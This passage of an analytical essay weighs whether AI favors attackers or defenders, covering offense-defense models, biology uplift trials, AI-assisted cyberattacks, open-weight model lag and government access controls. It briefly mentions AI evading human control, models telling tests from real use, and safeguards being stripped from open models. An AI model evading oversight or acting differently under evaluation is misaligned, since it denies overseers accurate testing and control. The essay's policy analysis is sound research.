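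Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its lines that an invader can exploit, but a large enough army can cover the whole front. If the pattern holds for AI, tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides found the same flaws with these tools.

The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every route of attack. Missile defense probably does not meet this condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of them hit, one missile gets through when each side has 10, and 100 get through when each side has 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. The worldwide sensors and stockpiles that Freitas proposed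 against replicators were an attempt at complete coverage. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, although arguments about AI misuse rely heavily on them.

Later work on AI has also avoided a general verdict. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might affect each. He found no single answer even for this field. He argued that it is more useful to ask whether and how AI will shift the balance, since the goal is to push it toward defense wherever it stands now. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) added that the same AI system can favor attack in one area and defense in another, depending partly on who has access to it and what safeguards it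 has, though they thought harmful uses are often easier to develop. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues the opposite for cyber conflict, that defense has more to gain from automation.

This makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that AI favors attackers, but there are good arguments for a narrower one. One is that the model above counts flaws, while an attacker, as Hendrycks and colleagues noted, needs only one. Suppose each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws. There is a 99% chance that the attackers have found the one flaw the defender missed, even though they can expect only 0.99 zero days, far below the peak of 25. If one flaw is enough for an attack, the defender gets almost no benefit from more searching until it has found every flaw.

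Defenders may also fail to keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result assumes companies will invest in defense. If the defender still finds 10 flaws while the attackers go from finding 10 to finding 90, the attackers' zero days rise from 9 to 81.

Shevlane and Dafoe raised a different problem, that many weaknesses AI can exploit are not in software. They were writing after OpenAI delayed the release of the largest version of GPT-2, a language model, in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed an argument from computer security, that publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this works for software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, but that weaknesses in society are harder to fix. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over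 the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion concerns what researchers should publish, not whether AI favors attackers overall. But it supports one part of Bostrom's reasoning, because a defense that spreads slowly leaves a longer period of vulnerability.

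The economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about an early version of Bostrom's 2019 paper, he wrote that he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He later added a comment from Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by an index of how many people they could kill. Nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

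This is a good objection to the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns technologies that nobody has invented yet. If one of them suddenly made mass killing easy, the record before it would look just as flat.

Hanson also worried about basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios. One can imagine disasters that stronger government would prevent and others that it would cause, and they are very hard to weigh against each other. In his paper, Bostrom said almost nothing about the possible downsides of stronger policing and global governance because he thought people already understood them. Hanson thought that anyone looking for new benefits of such control should look equally hard for new dangers, which seems fair given how much surveillance Bostrom was considering.

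### What nanotechnology policy was about

Governments eventually dealt with something called nanotechnology, but their main concerns differed from Bostrom's. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on its health and environmental effects, described this history with a co-author in The Conversation in 2023. Officials and researchers worried about toxic materials, regulation, social effects and a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Environmental groups objected to claims that the technology was safe, and extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers.

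Maynard and his co-author argued that nanotechnology's leaders handled this well by involving many people outside the field. A 2003 law committed the United States to broad participation, and companies, researchers and public bodies worked together on standards. The two scholars thought AI was doing worse, because the White House was consulting mainly the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings favored technical experts. Maynard and his co-author recommended involving the public and a wide range of experts early, whereas Bostrom advised restricting the technology and, as a last resort, using force.

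The reply is that this was a different technology with the same name. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its nanotechnology program in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler complains that the word "got hijacked" to fund research on nanomaterials. Success in managing those materials is weak evidence about whether anyone could have controlled replicators. It is also hard to know how much public involvement contributed to that success, since there was no comparable nanotechnology program without it.

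Public involvement still matters to the misuse argument, even though it would not deter someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Monitoring people or restricting access to AI would affect millions who intend no harm, and a government that has lost their trust will struggle to keep such measures in place. Hanson was more pessimistic. He thought policymakers had responded badly to extreme nanotechnology scenarios, and suspected that existing institutions handle such scenarios especially poorly.

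### AI that nobody is misusing

In Bostrom's 2002 argument about misuse, a person or a state must decide to misuse a replicator, because the replicator has no aims of its own. An AI system might pursue goals that neither its developers nor its users want. Bostrom listed that danger separately, so an account of AI risk modeled only on his nanotechnology entry would leave it out.

The estimates above show how easily the two dangers are confused. Ord's 1 in 10 was for AI with goals of its own, and he mentioned deliberate misuse as a separate threat. The 2008 survey asked how many people superintelligent AI would kill, but not whether anyone would have told it to. Neither figure is therefore an estimate of how likely AI misuse is to cause a catastrophe, and the growing concern about AI between 2008 and 2020 is not evidence that people came to accept an argument like Bostrom's about nanotechnology.

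The remedies differ as well. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that when harm comes from a defect in a technology, a key solution is to fix the technology, whereas protecting against attackers usually means changing the world around it. A model that does exactly what its user asks avoids one kind of defect but could be ideal for a terrorist.

A reasonable reply is that an argument about misuse doesn't have to cover every risk from AI. Vaccines and secure software are worth having whether or not AI systems turn out to have dangerous goals. Some precautions help with both misuse and dangerous goals. For example, testing a model before release can reveal that it is good at designing weapons or at evading human control, which Pilz and colleagues list together as dangerous capabilities.

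Other precautions against misuse depend on the AI being trustworthy. Bostrom's hope of using superintelligence to shorten the period of vulnerability would be unwise if the superintelligence were itself the threat. Restricting the most capable models to a few careful companies may keep them from terrorists, but if the first dangerous capability to appear is evading human control, the danger begins inside those companies.

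## Evidence on attackers, defenders and access to AI

Much of the dispute over applying Bostrom's argument to AI is factual. It concerns whether AI makes unskilled people dangerous, whether defenders keep up, whether anyone can control access to AI, and whether states are racing one another. Evidence on these questions grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, but most of it concerns cyberattacks. There is much less on biology, where the possible harm is greater.

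### What AI adds to a novice's skill

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, then comparing the results. Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, too small to distinguish from chance. An exercise at the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

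More recent results depend on where the work happens. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems, which they worked through on a computer. Of these novices, 47 had a technical background and ten came from fields such as philosophy. Those with access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

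In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with minimal experience of laboratory work in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together simulated the process of making a virus. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

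So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did show signs of a modest benefit, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowers the success rate, to 2.62. If the same factors applied to a whole attack, the 39% chance in the earlier worked example would become about 51% at the central estimate and 73% at the top of the range.

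The models often gave wrong answers on the more technical tasks, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual technique better by watching it.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But the participants were students rather than determined attackers, 40% of those with AI never showed it an image of their work, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that AI agents beat the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks, and a novice's lack of manual skill matters less if machines can do the bench work.

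*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares smaller trials, whose results are divided in the same way. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Anthropic's laboratory pilot with eight people found no evidence of uplift. Another controlled trial reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 for the company's Claude Opus 4, without a statistical test. That ratio is in line with the doubling or tripling that Amodei described, but it measures success at a test exercise rather than at an attack.

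The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial from November 2026 that compared two newer models on planning alone. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no control group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly, but the zeros suggest that the typical participant gained very little.

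The argument about misuse concerns rare successes, so the three people who scored above zero deserve more attention than the median score. Trials of this size provide almost no evidence about such rare successes. If one person in a thousand could carry out an attack with AI's help, a group of 77 would include no such person about 93% of the time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' weak result, because failing to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities.

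### Whether defenders keep up

Attacks on computers provide a much larger record. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued security fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, but that there was no comparable rise in attacks as late as September. By November, there was a comparable rise. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describe "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. In one case, an attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions for attacking a healthcare organization in Argentina, and the agent found and exploited a weakness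 within 90 minutes.

The NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. The attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is fairly good evidence that defense remains possible, but weaker evidence that defenders are keeping up, since many organizations don't follow good practice. In a Reuters survey, 16 security companies reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%, and some had turned victims away because they lacked the capacity to help (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*). The sample is small, and the companies profit from concern about attacks, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

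Counts of software flaws are also easy to misread. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of flaws. Because that share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The figures don't measure how much damage each one caused.

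Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is useless to attackers once the defender finds it, but in practice attackers can use it until someone writes a fix and users install it. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's count of a public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The ledger listed 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to software maintainers. Some of those reports may have been recent, so the fixed share of about 4% could rise.

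Publishing a fix can help attackers because it reveals where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an October 2026 test on the Firefox web browser. The open model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Hendrycks and colleagues had given web browsers as an example of software that frequent updates make much safer. Updates still help, but developers now have less time to deliver them.

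Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated tool a clear signal to learn from, and failure usually does the attacker little harm. Defense has no such signal, and it takes place on systems that people are using, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A human therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

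Good security practice may soon become less reliable against the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into its hardest network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) puts the newer model's median cost per success at $168. However, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. In response, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) cautions that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization, but advises installing fixes within hours rather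 than days.

No one can protect people from a pathogen within hours. A vaccine has to go through development, safety trials and manufacture, and then be given to people one at a time, whereas a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. An administrator can also often undo a mistake or restore lost data from a backup, but people who die before a vaccine reaches them cannot be brought back.

But biology is harder for attackers too. A hacker's AI agent can try thousands of approaches in an afternoon and immediately see which worked, while laboratory work is slow and, as Hong and colleagues' participants found, often fails for reasons a novice can't identify. Judging from the cyber record may therefore lead us to overestimate how easily attackers would succeed in biology and underestimate how badly defenders would struggle if an attack succeeded. The record is better evidence of how people behave.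 In it, criminals adopted AI soon after it became cheap and useful, and many organizations left known weaknesses open despite years of warnings.

### Who can get the models

Training a leading AI model requires a large, recognizable facility, which Bostrom thought nanotechnology would not need. Bengio and colleagues reported that developers had announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers, which are hard to hide. But anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them, and running the model takes far less equipment than training it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

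Some developers publish their models' weights. How far these open models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their general capability on December 3, 2026. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, so the gap to the laboratories' private models may be larger.

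Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate from that October. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap widened. These figures don't measure the lag in biology, and AISI warned against applying its own to other capabilities.

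A lead of a few months provides the preparation time that Pilz and colleagues hoped for. That is long enough to fix much software if people act, but usually too short to vaccinate a population against a new pathogen. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will match the performance in AISI's latest test. Once that happens, no government or developer can recall them. AISI found that users can remove the safeguards from open models and run copies where nobody can monitor them. It also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests.

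Keeping a model closed also gives only partial protection. The resellers that the NCSC described illegally sell access to closed models, which makes it harder for a developer to know who is using its system. But a developer can close an account when it discovers misuse, and a government can order the developer to withdraw the model.

The United States government restricted access to advanced AI models in June 2026, as described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models and had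 disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

The episode shows that a government can restrict a closed model within days, but not that the restriction prevented any attack. The same method would not work on weights people have already downloaded. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open models. Restricting them would also hurt defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said his company had used one to help defend itself during a breach and that such tools could fend off many more attacks. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

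Bostrom's premise that access would be hard to control therefore fits AI models poorly during training but quite well once their weights are public.

### Whether states are racing

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. People who think their companies cannot safely slow down alone would be expected to ask for outside help, and to that extent the letter is consistent with a race. But AI companies compete for customers and investment whether or not their governments are preparing for war.

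Amodei proposed specific rules in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, accept outside testing, host independent evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown.

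Axios (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. Large laboratories could afford evaluators and compulsory tests more easily than small rivals could. That is a reason to examine the details of the rules, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

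On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model is 93 days behind the best public closed model, so a wait of 60 to 90 days that applied only to American companies could use up most of that lead. The comparison is rough, because the companies have stronger private models and could continue other work while they waited. Even so, the risk of losing a lead could make a country hesitate to slow down unless its rivals agreed to do the same.

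China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, in a draft of October 16 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already released as open source, so it would do little about the open models that attackers can already download. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But a government that wanted to preserve an advantage over its rivals might write much the same rules, so the draft alone is not enough to tell which motive matters more.

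In June the American government made a leading company withdraw its best models for 19 days, which it would probably not have done if it cared only about staying ahead in the AI race. But the order did not necessarily slow work inside the company, and keeping a powerful model away from foreigners can itself be a way of competing.

Even a clear race to build AI would not in itself be evidence of an incentive to strike first. Gubrud's crisis instability requires a state to believe that waiting would leave it worse off than attacking. Better evidence would be military plans to disable a rival's data centers early in a crisis, or officials concluding that a rival was about to gain an irreversible lead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects, but a state that can attack does not necessarily have a reason to attack first. The letter,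 Amodei's proposals and the export rules are evidence of competition and of attempts to restrain it, but they do not show that any government has such a reason.
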